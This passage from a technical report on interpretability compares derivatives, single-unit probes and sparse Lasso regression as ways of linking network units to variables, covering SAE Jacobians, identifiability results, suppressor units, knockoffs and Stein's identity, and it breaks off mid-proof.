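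### How well do derivatives predict larger changes?

The tanh unit shows that a derivative near zero need not mean a small effect. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in trained networks, for connections between SAE latents. They studied one multilayer perceptron (MLP) in Pythia language models, a block that transforms the model's activations at each word separately. They trained one SAE on the block's input and another on its output. Each entry of their Jacobian is the derivative of an output latent with respect to an input latent, so it measures how sensitive one unit is to another.

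A full table of derivatives would have about a trillion entries for a typical batch of text. But each SAE allows only 32 latents to be active for any word. The team computed derivatives only between active latents, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per word. They also added the sum of the absolute derivatives to the training objective, so that each output latent would depend strongly on only a few input latents.

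To test the derivatives, the team subtracted 1 from an input latent and recorded how much an output latent changed. Subtracting 1 is a large change, as the median value of an active input latent was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the size of the output change nearly matched the size of the derivative.

The failures formed a distinct cluster, roughly 2.5% of samples, in which the derivative was near zero but the output latent changed a lot. In most of these pairs, the output latent is inactive until the input latent crosses a threshold, then jumps to an active value. If the input latent starts just above the threshold, the derivative can be almost zero, but subtracting 1 from the input latent switches the output latent off. Of 10,000 relationships that the team classified, 88% were linear, 10% had such a jump, and 2% had some other shape.

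This is good evidence that derivatives can predict large changes, but the experiment made prediction easier in several ways. Farnik and colleagues changed one latent at a time, within one block, and their training penalty itself increased the share of linear relationships. They excluded inactive latents, so the test can't show what would happen if one switched on. The penalty also pushes most Jacobian entries towards zero, so many of the successes were probably pairs in which a near-zero derivative correctly predicted almost no change. If so, errors could be more common among the pairs that matter most.

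The team also compared trained language models with copies that had random weights, the baseline from the previous section. The trained models had sparser Jacobians, and the difference was larger with the penalty than without it. So the sparsity reflects something the models learned and is not just a product of the SAEs.

### Checking derivatives against known equations

For most networks, there is no correct derivative to compare with. Higgs and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that began as a simplified model of convection. Its state has three numbers, x, y and z, and traces a path with two lobes. The team trained a network to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, which it did with an R² of 0.9999. They scored the network's inputs against its outputs, not its hidden units, but the same formulas apply to both.

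Because the equations are known, the team calculated the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one. From these derivatives they built two references for contributions, one by multiplying the derivatives by the state and one by integrating them along a path. They then compared these references with seven methods applied to the network at 500 points.

The methods fell into three groups, which used plain derivatives, derivatives multiplied by the input, or comparisons with an explicit baseline. Signed scores from plain derivatives were almost uncorrelated with those from derivatives multiplied by the input (between −0.08 and 0.02), and the correlation between their absolute values was at most 0.35. The absolute values of scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with references that used the same definition, excluding one method that propagates only positive contributions.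 The correlation was 0.19 to 0.33 when the reference used a different definition.

Sensitivity (∂y/∂z) and contribution (z · ∂y/∂z) are different quantities, so a study that ranks units by one can disagree with a study that ranks them by the other, even if both calculations are correct.

The experiment also showed that a network can forecast accurately without having accurate derivatives. Near the crossing between the two lobes, where small disturbances grow quickly, the network's forecasts were least accurate but its derivatives were closest to the true ones. Inside the lobes, its forecasts were better but its derivatives were worse. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong derivatives. They cite a similar problem in the weather model GraphCast, whose derivatives overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared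 with a conventional weather model. A Jacobian always describes the network, but it describes the atmosphere only to the extent that the network has learned the atmosphere's own responses.

### When the inputs are correlated

A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one variable while holding the others fixed. If two variables always move together in the training data, that change never occurs there. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The units z = x₁, z = x₂ and z = 10x₁ − 9x₂ then have the same values on all the data, so every probe gives them the same scores. Their derivatives with respect to (x₁, x₂), however, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9).

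In *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025) faced this problem with the Fermi-Hubbard model, a quantum model of electrons that hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when they share one. For each site, an autoencoder received three averages: the number of electrons there, how often two electrons shared the site, and a measure of hopping to the next site. The differences between the sites' energies determine all these averages, so with L sites the data have only L − 1 degrees of freedom. The autoencoder's error dropped sharply once it had L − 1 units, and more units did not help.

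To interpret the units, the team computed the encoder's Jacobian for 10,000 samples of a six-site system, with 18 inputs and five units. The entries varied little between samples, with standard deviations that added up to about 16% of the total size of their means. The encoder was therefore close to linear on these data, and averaging its Jacobians lost little information. The autoencoder as a whole still needed its nonlinear layers, because replacing the encoder and decoder with linear ones made the reconstruction error a hundred times larger. Electron numbers and shared sites had larger derivatives than hopping.

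But Frohnert and colleagues warn that the individual entries give limited insight into which inputs matter, because the inputs are correlated and the units depend on one another. The 18 inputs vary in only five independent ways, so changing a single input almost always produces a combination of values that no ground state has. The team therefore combined the entries for each kind of input into a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Squaring prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling, and rotating the units, which replaces them with an equivalent set of mixtures, doesn't change the norm. The three kinds of input ranked in the same order for systems of different sizes and across three independently trained models.

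The norm stays the same however we mix the units, so it is a more trustworthy measure of which inputs the encoder uses, but it cannot show which unit holds a variable. It is built from the same derivatives, so it still has the underlying problem with correlated inputs.

The problem also occurs inside language models. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) found that in the middle and later layers, the part of the averaged Jacobian that lies along the data largely cancels out, so the result depends on directions that real activations do not take.

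One alternative is to measure how much of a unit's variation a variable explains over the whole dataset, instead of how the unit responds to a small change in that variable. Antal, Chesebro and colleagues (2023) did this in *Achieving Occam's Razor* for a network that predicts the orbit of one body around another. Its four inputs are the two bodies' masses, their closest distance and the angular velocity at that point. All the information has to pass through a narrow layer, in which two units were enough. The inputs were correlated because the team had kept only moderately elongated orbits, so they chose a method that separates what each input explains by itself from what it explains through its correlation with others.

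The mass of the orbiting body cancels out of the equations, and the method correctly showed that neither unit depended on it. One unit depended on the other three inputs, and the second only on the closest distance. A measure of this kind also avoids saturation and cancellation. Both tanh(5x) and x² would score 1, apart from estimation error, because x completely determines each of them. But like a derivative, the measure does not show whether x can be recovered from the unit.

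The textbook description of an orbit also uses two numbers, its eccentricity and a measure of its size, but each depends on all three inputs. The network learned a different pair that describes the same orbits. Antal and colleagues point out that other pairs would predict the orbits equally well. They suggest adding a constraint during training that favours units that depend on few inputs.

### Training a network to have a sparse Jacobian

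Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its input does not favor giving each generative factor its own unit. We can rotate the units and let the decoder undo the rotation, and the reconstruction will be exactly the same. If the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, even the distribution of the units stays the same.

A penalty on the decoder's derivatives can favor one rotation of the hidden units over another. Suppose two units each control a different observed variable with a derivative of 1. If we rotate the units by 45°, each of the four derivatives has a size of about 0.71.

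| | Separate units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero derivatives | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2.83 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 2 |

Penalising absolute values favours the separate units, but penalising squares does not, because rotation leaves the sum of squares, and therefore the Frobenius norm, unchanged. Rhodes and Lee tried the absolute-value penalty in 2021 on variational autoencoders, whose training pushes the units towards a fixed normal distribution. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) reports that Rhodes and Lee's experiments showed the penalty helps to remove the ambiguity.

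Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, proved that under certain conditions a sparse Jacobian is enough to recover the true factors. They assume that independent factors s₁, …, sₙ produce the observed variables through an unknown smooth function, x = f(s), which has a smooth inverse. Their main condition, structural sparsity, requires that for every factor there is a set of observed variables that have only that factor in common. In this example, a cross means that the variable depends on the factor:

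| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | × | × | |
| x₂ | | × | × |
| x₃ | × | | × |

The variables x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃, so the condition holds even though every observed variable mixes two factors. The condition fails for a factor if another factor affects every variable that the first affects. In photographs of a cup, for example, it fails for the cup's position if a lamp changes the brightness of every pixel.

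The theorem also requires that the derivatives vary enough between inputs, which excludes exactly linear functions, and that the learned decoder has no more non-zero derivatives than the true function. A penalty during training is meant to ensure the latter. If all the conditions hold, each learned unit is an invertible function of exactly one factor. The units' order, scales, signs and curvature remain arbitrary, so a unit that equals the cube of a factor still counts as a perfect recovery.

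These assumptions are demanding. Because f has an inverse, there must be as many factors as observed variables, but an image has millions of pixels and far fewer factors. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) extends the result to cases with more observed variables than factors. Structural sparsity is also easier to satisfy in these cases, since there are more variables to choose a suitable set from. The paper also allows some factors to depend on each other or violate the sparsity condition, provided that their distribution changes with some other variable, such as where the data were collected. Each remaining factor can still get its own unit, but the theorem separates the exceptions only as a group.

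Matthes and colleagues dropped the assumption of statistical independence and defined factors by their effects on the observed variables. One of their conditions allows two factors to affect overlapping sets of variables, but neither set may contain the other. For single factors, this amounts to structural sparsity imposed at every input. This condition fails, for example, if an object is visible only through its reflection in another object, because every pixel it affects then also depends on the other object. A second condition requires any mixture of the factors to give a strictly less sparse Jacobian than the factors themselves. For single factors, this holds whenever each one shares fewer than half of its variables with the others.

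The proofs use the number of non-zero derivatives, which changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Matthes and colleagues tested a smooth substitute. For each observed variable, it multiplies the sizes of the derivatives with respect to different groups of units, then adds up the products. It is zero if no variable depends on more than one group. On synthetic data with two, three or five groups, autoencoders trained with this penalty recovered the factors well if the groups affected mostly separate variables. As the overlap grew, training was more likely to settle on a poor solution, even where the true factors still met the theorem's conditions.

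## What does a sparse regression coefficient measure?

The absolute-value penalty that favours sparse Jacobians also makes Lasso regressions sparse. A unit's coefficient reflects what the unit adds to the prediction when all the other units are available. The coefficient can therefore be zero for a unit that predicts the variable almost perfectly, and large for a unit that contains no information about it.

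### How the penalty produces exact zeros

Let v be the variable and z₁, …, zₚ the units, all standardised. The Lasso chooses the coefficients β₁, …, βₚ that minimise

½ E(v − Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|,

where E is the average over examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and a large enough λ makes every coefficient zero.

Suppose there is only one unit, and it has a positive correlation r with the variable. Raising its coefficient from zero to a small value β reduces the error term by about rβ and adds λβ to the penalty. If r is smaller than λ, the penalty rises by more than the error term falls, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. If r is larger, the coefficient is r − λ.

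Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients instead, with the term (λ/2) Σᵢ βᵢ². For a small β, the penalty λβ²/2 is tiny compared with the gain of rβ, so every unit with a nonzero correlation gets some weight. The solution for one unit is r/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, ridge gives the unit a coefficient of 0.21 and the Lasso gives it zero.

With many units, the same comparison applies to whatever the other units leave unexplained. Let e = v − Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ be the residual. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, sets out the conditions that every Lasso solution satisfies, which for standardised units are

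- Cov(zᵢ, e) = λ · sign(βᵢ) if βᵢ is not zero
- |Cov(zᵢ, e)| ≤ λ if βᵢ is zero

A zero coefficient therefore means that the unit correlates too weakly with the residual to outweigh the penalty. The unit may still correlate strongly with the variable.

The number of selected units depends on λ. If three uncorrelated units have correlations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 with the variable, the Lasso selects all three at λ = 0.1, two at λ = 0.3 and one at λ = 0.6. The number of examples also sets a limit, because a unique Lasso solution never has more non-zero coefficients than there are examples. With 100 examples and 4,096 units, that solution includes at most 100 units, however many encode the variable.

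### Redundant units

Suppose unit a predicts the variable with an R² of 0.90, and unit b equals unit a plus a little independent noise, with about 1% of a's variance. Unit b then has an R² of 0.891. A single-unit probe would treat the two as nearly equivalent, but regressions on both units, with unlimited data, treat them very differently:

| | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit R² | 0.900 | 0.891 |
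| Least squares coefficient | 0.949 | 0 |
| Lasso coefficient (λ = 0.1) | 0.849 | 0 |
| Ridge coefficient (λ = 0.1) | 0.474 | 0.429 |

Unit b is a noisier version of unit a, and their correlation is 0.995. The Lasso gives b a coefficient of zero at every penalty λ. When only a has a non-zero coefficient, a's covariance with the residual is λ and b's is 0.995λ, just below the λ that b would need to enter the model. Least squares also gives b a coefficient of zero, because b adds nothing once a is known. Ridge gives b a non-zero coefficient because two moderate coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than one large coefficient.

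The Lasso's selection depends on the scale of the units, because a unit with larger values needs a smaller coefficient to make the same contribution and so incurs a smaller penalty. If we multiply b by ten and leave a unchanged, the Lasso at λ = 0.1 selects b and sets the coefficient of a to zero. Standardising prevents this, but it is also a choice about which units to favour. An SAE latent that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Standardising scales it up by about ten, so the penalty for the same contribution is about a tenth as large.

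When two units are exact duplicates, the Lasso has no unique solution. If their coefficients must sum to 0.8, then 0.8 and 0, 0 and 0.8, and 0.4 and 0.4 all give the same predictions and the same penalty. Ridge always splits the total equally, because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares.

The ambiguity can also involve larger groups of units that are not duplicates. In an example with five observations and ten predictors, Tibshirani ran two algorithms on the same Lasso problem. One gave the fourth predictor a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it zero. Both solutions were correct. All solutions to the same Lasso problem give the same predictions, and a predictor's coefficient cannot be positive in one solution and negative in another. Tibshirani also shows how to compute the range of each coefficient over all solutions, which identifies the predictors that every solution includes.

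Such ties essentially never occur if the predictors' values come from a continuous distribution. SAE latents don't meet this condition because they are exactly zero on most inputs. If two latents fire only on the same single example in the dataset, they become exact duplicates when standardised.

The elastic net combines the two penalties, λ₁ Σᵢ |βᵢ| + (λ₂/2) Σᵢ βᵢ². Its solution is always unique, according to Gallier and Quaintance (2025). *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced the method and reports that strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together, while the solution stays about as sparse as the Lasso's. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, the units in the table get coefficients of 0.427 and 0.381. The elastic net is better than the Lasso for finding every unit that carries a variable, while the Lasso suits a researcher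 who wants a short list of units that is enough to predict the variable.

### Filters and patterns

The opposite error is to assign a unit to a variable it carries no information about. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this error by distinguishing a filter from an activation pattern. A filter is the list of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and an activation pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A filter must both amplify the signal and cancel noise, so a measurement with a large weight may contain the signal or may only help cancel noise.

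In one example, two channels record brain activity under two conditions. Channel 1 averages +1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, even though channel 2 contains no signal. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels much of the noise in channel 1, reducing the variance within each condition from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the condition rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum.

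Channel 2 corresponds to a suppressor unit. Its regression coefficient is correct, because the channel improves the prediction, but assigning the variable to that channel would be a mistake. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that a weight reflects a predictor's contribution "in the context of the rest of the model".

Haufe and colleagues prove that any linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern. In this report's notation the conversion is

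A = Σ_z W Σ_v̂⁻¹.

The formula is A = Σ_z W Σ_v̂⁻¹, where W holds the weights, Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the units, and Σ_v̂ is the covariance matrix of the predictions v̂ = Wᵀz. Both A and W have one row per unit and one column per predicted variable. For a single variable, the formula gives unit i the value Cov(zᵢ, v̂)/Var(v̂), which is the slope of a straight-line fit that predicts the unit from the prediction.

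For the two channels, Σ_z has to include the difference between the conditions, which raises channel 1's variance from 1.02 to 3.27. Multiplying by the weights (1, 2) gives

- channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
- channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the prediction is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the formula has removed the suppressor. The formula also restores redundant units. When applied to the Lasso coefficients of units a and b, it gives b 0.995 times the value it gives a.

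For least squares, the pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the variable, so with standardised units it ranks them exactly as single-unit probes do. The Lasso's pattern can differ, but only slightly if the penalty is small. By the conditions above, each unit's covariance with the residual is at most λ in absolute value, so its covariance with the prediction is within λ of its covariance with the variable.

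Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped with a weak signal. The filters had a correlation with the true signal pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an absolute-value penalty and 0.76 with a squared one. The converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor and no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have been significantly different from zero in a statistical test.

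Sparse weights aren't necessarily easier to interpret, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that is present in many channels, and a filter may need many weights to extract a signal that is present in only one. If there is reason to believe that only a few units carry the variable, Haufe and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts the units from the variable, with the Lasso's penalty applied to the pattern instead of the weights.

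### How often do large weights mislead?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues' examples had unusually weak signals. They took five minutes of recordings from electrodes in a resting patient's brain, divided them into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to the trials of one. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that received it, from 2 to all 38. Then they trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a method that selects a sparse set of channels.

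Channels without a signal sometimes got substantial weights, but only when the signal was weak. In most cases they were unlikely to rank among the top ten channels, and the sparse method made fewer such errors. Single-channel tests also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

This is a useful correction, since noise matters less when the signal is strong. But the data came from one patient, the team didn't vary how the noise was correlated between channels, and neither classifier was the Lasso. They also concede that it is hard to know whether a given dataset is one of the safe cases. In a neural network, the "noise" in a unit includes everything else the unit represents. In DINOv3, the figures' positions explained less than a fifth of the layer's variance, so networks may often be closer to the weak-signal case.

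### Causal readings of the two kinds of evidence

A single-unit score shows whether a unit is related to the variable. A regression coefficient shows whether it remains related once the other units are known. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what follows from each finding and from both together. If the experimenter sets the variable at random, as with a stimulus, the rules are:

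| Related by itself | Related given all the others | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The variable affects the unit |
| Yes | No | The variable affects the unit, but only through other measured units |
| No | Yes | The variable does not affect the unit, which provides context for reading the others |
| No | No | Neither |

The second column alone doesn't show whether the variable affects a unit. The entry is yes for a suppressor, although the variable doesn't affect it, and no for a redundant unit, although the variable does. Weichwald and colleagues don't regard this as a defect of regression. Combined with single-unit scores, the coefficients distinguish direct from indirect effects, which single-unit scores alone can't do. In brain recordings from 18 people instructed either to rest or to plan an arm movement, this comparison suggested that the instruction affected certain rhythms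 over sensorimotor or visual areas directly, and affected higher areas only through other brain activity.

The rules support weaker causal conclusions for a response, such as a network's output. A unit unrelated to the output is not a cause of it, but a related unit may either cause the output or only share a cause with it. If the relation disappears after conditioning on the other units, the unit is not a direct cause, though it may still be an indirect one.

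All of this assumes that the researcher can detect every dependence, including nonlinear ones. A linear probe would miss the effect of x on a unit equal to x². A Lasso coefficient of zero is also weaker evidence than the table requires, because the penalty can remove a unit that improves the prediction slightly. The rules also assume that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, which fails for exact duplicates. If two units both copy the variable, each is independent of it given the other, so the rules would imply that the variable reaches each unit only through the other.

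### When does the Lasso find the right set?

For regression, the correct set is the set of units with non-zero coefficients in the best linear prediction from unlimited data. It includes suppressors and leaves out units like b, so it differs from the set of units that carry the variable. The Lasso may fail to find even the regression set.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that success depends on what they call the irrepresentable condition. Call the units in the right set relevant, and predict each irrelevant unit from them by least squares. Give each coefficient in this prediction a plus or minus according to the sign of the relevant unit's own coefficient for the variable, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant unit:

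|C_jR C_RR⁻¹ s| < 1.

Here C_RR contains the correlations among the relevant units, C_jR contains the correlations between irrelevant unit j and the relevant units, and s contains the signs (+1 or −1) of the relevant units' true coefficients. Apart from a technicality about totals that approach 1, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to select exactly the relevant units, with the right signs, as the data grow.

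Zhao and Yu illustrate it with two independent predictors, x₁ and x₂, and a third that mixes them:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ × noise.

If the outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 and the condition fails. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, the Lasso picked x₃ first, because x₃ has a larger covariance with the outcome (10/3) than x₁ (2) or x₂ (3), and never dropped it. If the outcome is instead −2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, with the same correlations between the predictors, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the Lasso drops x₃ at a suitable penalty.

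For units a and b, the total is 0.995, so the condition only just holds. A smaller margin makes it harder for the Lasso to find the right set from limited data.

The condition always holds when all correlations between units are below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant units. This limit is 0.11 for five relevant units and 0.026 for 20. Zhao and Yu also tested the condition on random correlation matrices. It held for 83% of them with 4 relevant predictors out of 32, but for only 1.3% with 16 out of 32. With 256 predictors, it held for 19.5% when 32 were relevant and for none when 64 were. Real activations don't have random correlations, but this trend suggests that the condition may often fail for variables that a network spreads over many units.

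A researcher can't check the condition directly without knowing the right set. Choosing λ by prediction accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and Yu cite a proof that, even with uncorrelated predictors, the penalty that gives the most accurate estimates does not reliably select the right set.

### Selection frequency over resamples

Stability selection is one way to detect units that the Lasso selects only because of a few examples. The researcher draws many random halves of the data, runs the Lasso on each, and records how often each unit gets a non-zero coefficient. Only units above a threshold, such as 80% of the runs, count as selected.

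The choice between near-duplicates such as a and b can also change with the sample. With unlimited data, the Lasso always picks a first. But if the units and the variable are normally distributed, b will have the higher correlation with the variable in about one in seven random samples of 50 examples, and the Lasso will then pick b first.

A good unit can have a low selection frequency because it competes with another good unit. If two units are equally noisy copies of the same signal and the penalty lets the Lasso keep only one, each is selected about half the time and neither reaches the threshold, although nearly every run selects one of them. To avoid this, one can group highly correlated units beforehand and count how often the Lasso selects any member of a group. A high frequency doesn't rule out a suppressor, since the misleading weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulation were stable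 across datasets.

### Knockoffs

The second safeguard estimates how many of the selected units are false discoveries, meaning units that add nothing to the prediction given the others. For each unit, the researcher generates an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, without using the variable's values. Swapping any unit with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all units and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other units as the original, but adds no information about the variable beyond what the real units provide.

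The researcher then runs the Lasso on the units and twins together and computes, for each unit,

Wᵢ = |coefficient of unit i| − |coefficient of its twin|.

If a unit adds nothing, it is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many of those at or above t got there by chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below q, the method selects the units with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

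(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The variable was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the data were 4,096 such sentences. The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. The selected latents included some that fired on most sentences and one that fired on only 5%.

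Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries among the selected latents but not the number of informative latents it misses. It correctly leaves out a latent that only duplicates information in others, even if that latent predicts sentiment well by itself. Strong correlations also make each twin closely resemble its original, so it is hard for any latent to score well above its twin. Enkhbayar calls the latents with the most negative W misleading, but the method assumes that such values arise by chance.

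The guarantee for the selected latents is also only approximate here. It requires twins with the right joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were normally distributed, but real SAE latents are often exactly zero. The experiment used a single random set of twins, and another set could have selected somewhat different latents.

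## When must the three scores agree?

Suppose the input variables are independent and each has its own unit, a rescaled copy of it. After standardising, every unit equals its variable, perhaps with the sign flipped. Each unit then has a derivative of 1 or −1 and a single-unit R² of 1 for its own variable, and both scores are 0 for the other variables. A Lasso regression that predicts a variable from all the units gives that variable's own unit a coefficient of size 1 − λ, for any penalty λ below 1, and gives every other unit zero. All three scores therefore assign each unit to its own variable.

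If the variables are correlated but the units are still copies, only the probe score changes. With a correlation of 0.8, the copy of x₁ predicts x₂ with an R² of 0.64, but its derivative with respect to x₂ is still 0. Its Lasso coefficient is also 0, because the copy of x₂ leaves only λx₂ unexplained, and the covariance of x₁ with that residual is 0.8λ, below the λ needed for a nonzero coefficient. The probe score still assigns x₂ to its own copy, which has an R² of 1.

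If the variables are independent but each unit is a nonlinear function of its variable, the scores still agree that the unit does not depend on the other variables, but they can disagree about its own variable. For z = x², the linear R² and the Lasso coefficient are zero even though the unit responds to x almost everywhere.

The scores can disagree much more when units mix variables, even in a very small linear network.

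### A network with two units

Let u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ. How strongly does each score associate each unit with x₂?

The derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 for u₁ and 1 for u₂. Least squares instead gives coefficients of −1 for u₁ and 1 for u₂, whatever the correlation between the variables, because x₂ = u₂ − u₁ exactly.

The single-unit R² is the squared covariance divided by the two variances. For u₁ it is ρ². For u₂, the covariance with x₂ is 1 + ρ and the variance is 2 + 2ρ, so

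R² = (1 + ρ)² / (2 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2.

For the Lasso, we first standardise the units. This leaves u₁ unchanged and divides u₂ by √(2 + 2ρ). Let c = √((1 + ρ)/2), which is the correlation of u₂ with x₂ and also with u₁. At a fairly strong penalty the Lasso selects only u₂, with the coefficient c − λ. The covariance between u₁ and the residual is then

ρ − (c − λ)c = −(1 − c²) + λc,

because ρ = 2c² − 1. By the conditions in the previous section, u₁ stays out as long as this covariance is not below −λ. That requires λ(1 + c) ≥ 1 − c², which simplifies to

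λ ≥ 1 − c.

For independent variables, c is 0.707, so the Lasso drops u₁ once the penalty λ exceeds about 0.293. For a correlation of 0.8, c is 0.949 and the threshold falls to about 0.051, because u₂ alone predicts x₂ better and adding u₁ improves the prediction less. Below the threshold, the coefficient of u₁ is −1 + λ/(1 − c), which is −1 when the penalty is zero.

| Score for x₂ | u₁ (ρ = 0) | u₂ (ρ = 0) | u₁ (ρ = 0.8) | u₂ (ρ = 0.8) |
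|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Single-unit R² | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Least squares, raw units | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lasso, standardised units, λ = 0.1 | −0.66 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.85 |

When x₁ and x₂ are independent, u₁ is a suppressor, meaning it contains no information about x₂ but helps predict x₂ by cancelling the x₁ in u₂. If the two variables are correlated, u₁ predicts x₂ fairly well, although the network computes u₁ without using x₂.

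In all these cases u₂ has the largest score for x₂, so the scores agree on the assignment and disagree only about u₁. If the correlation is −0.8, only the derivative still assigns x₂ to u₂. The two variables largely cancel in u₂, so its R² for x₂ falls to 0.10, while u₁ still has an R² of 0.64. Least squares on standardised units also gives u₁ the coefficient larger in magnitude (−1 against 0.63), and the Lasso selects u₁ alone for penalties between about 0.43 and 0.80.

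The scores for x₁ differ as well. The derivatives of u₁ and u₂ with respect to x₁ are both 1, as is the derivative of u₂ with respect to x₂. The R² of u₂ is also the same for both variables. But because u₁ equals x₁, the Lasso gives u₂ a coefficient of zero for x₁ at every penalty. Derivatives and probes therefore score u₂ equally for both variables, and only the regression scores it higher for x₂.

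In ridge regression on the standardised units, the penalty can change even the sign of a coefficient. With a correlation of 0.8, the coefficient of u₁ for x₂ is −1 without a penalty, zero at λ = 0.125 and 0.23 at λ = 1. A strong ridge penalty makes the coefficients nearly proportional to each unit's correlation with the variable, which is positive here. We can therefore infer little about how u₁ relates to x₂ from the sign of the coefficient unless we also know the penalty.

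### The Jacobian and its inverse

Any linear network without constant terms has the form z = Ax, where A is a matrix with one row per unit and one column per variable. Its unit-by-input Jacobian is A. If A is invertible, then x = A⁻¹z, so a least-squares regression that predicts the variables from the units has the coefficients A⁻¹. The inverse has one row per variable, so we have to transpose it to compare it with A. For the two-unit network, this gives:

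| | Jacobian, x₁ | Jacobian, x₂ | Regression, x₁ | Regression, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Jacobian and its inverse are both correct descriptions of the same network, the first for computing units from variables and the second for recovering variables from units. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between patterns and filters takes the same form when there are as many filters as channels, because the patterns are then the transposed inverse of the filters.

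If each hidden unit copies one variable at some scale, A is a scaled permutation matrix, with one non-zero entry in each row and column. Its transposed inverse has non-zero entries in the same places, with each scale a replaced by 1/a. On the raw scales, the hidden unit with the largest derivative therefore gets the smallest coefficient, which is another reason to standardise.

In general, even the number of non-zero entries can differ between the Jacobian and its inverse. Suppose ten units are running totals, so that the first is x₁, the second is x₁ + x₂, and the tenth is the sum of all ten variables. The Jacobian has 55 non-zero entries out of 100. But each variable after the first is the difference between two neighbouring totals, so the inverse has only 19. A training penalty that favours sparse Jacobians would be high for this network, although a sparse regression on its units works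 very well.

The scores can also agree perfectly when no unit holds a single variable, so their agreement is not evidence that a variable has its own unit. If the variables are independent and we rotate them by 45°, the units are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. A rotation matrix equals its own transposed inverse, so the derivatives match the least-squares coefficients. Each has an absolute value of 0.71, and every single-unit R² is 0.5.

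### Stein's identity

For a linear network, regressing the units on the variables, instead of the other way round, gives exactly the Jacobian. Stein's identity extends this to nonlinear units if the inputs are normally distributed. Let x have the covariance matrix Σ, and let f(x) be the value of a unit. Then

E[∇f(x)] = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)).

The left side contains the unit's mean derivatives with respect to each variable, and the right side contains the least-squares coefficients from predicting the unit from all the variables. The identity is named after the statistician Charles Stein, and the usual reference is *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Stein, 1981).

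The proof uses integration by parts. For one standard normal variable, the density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so

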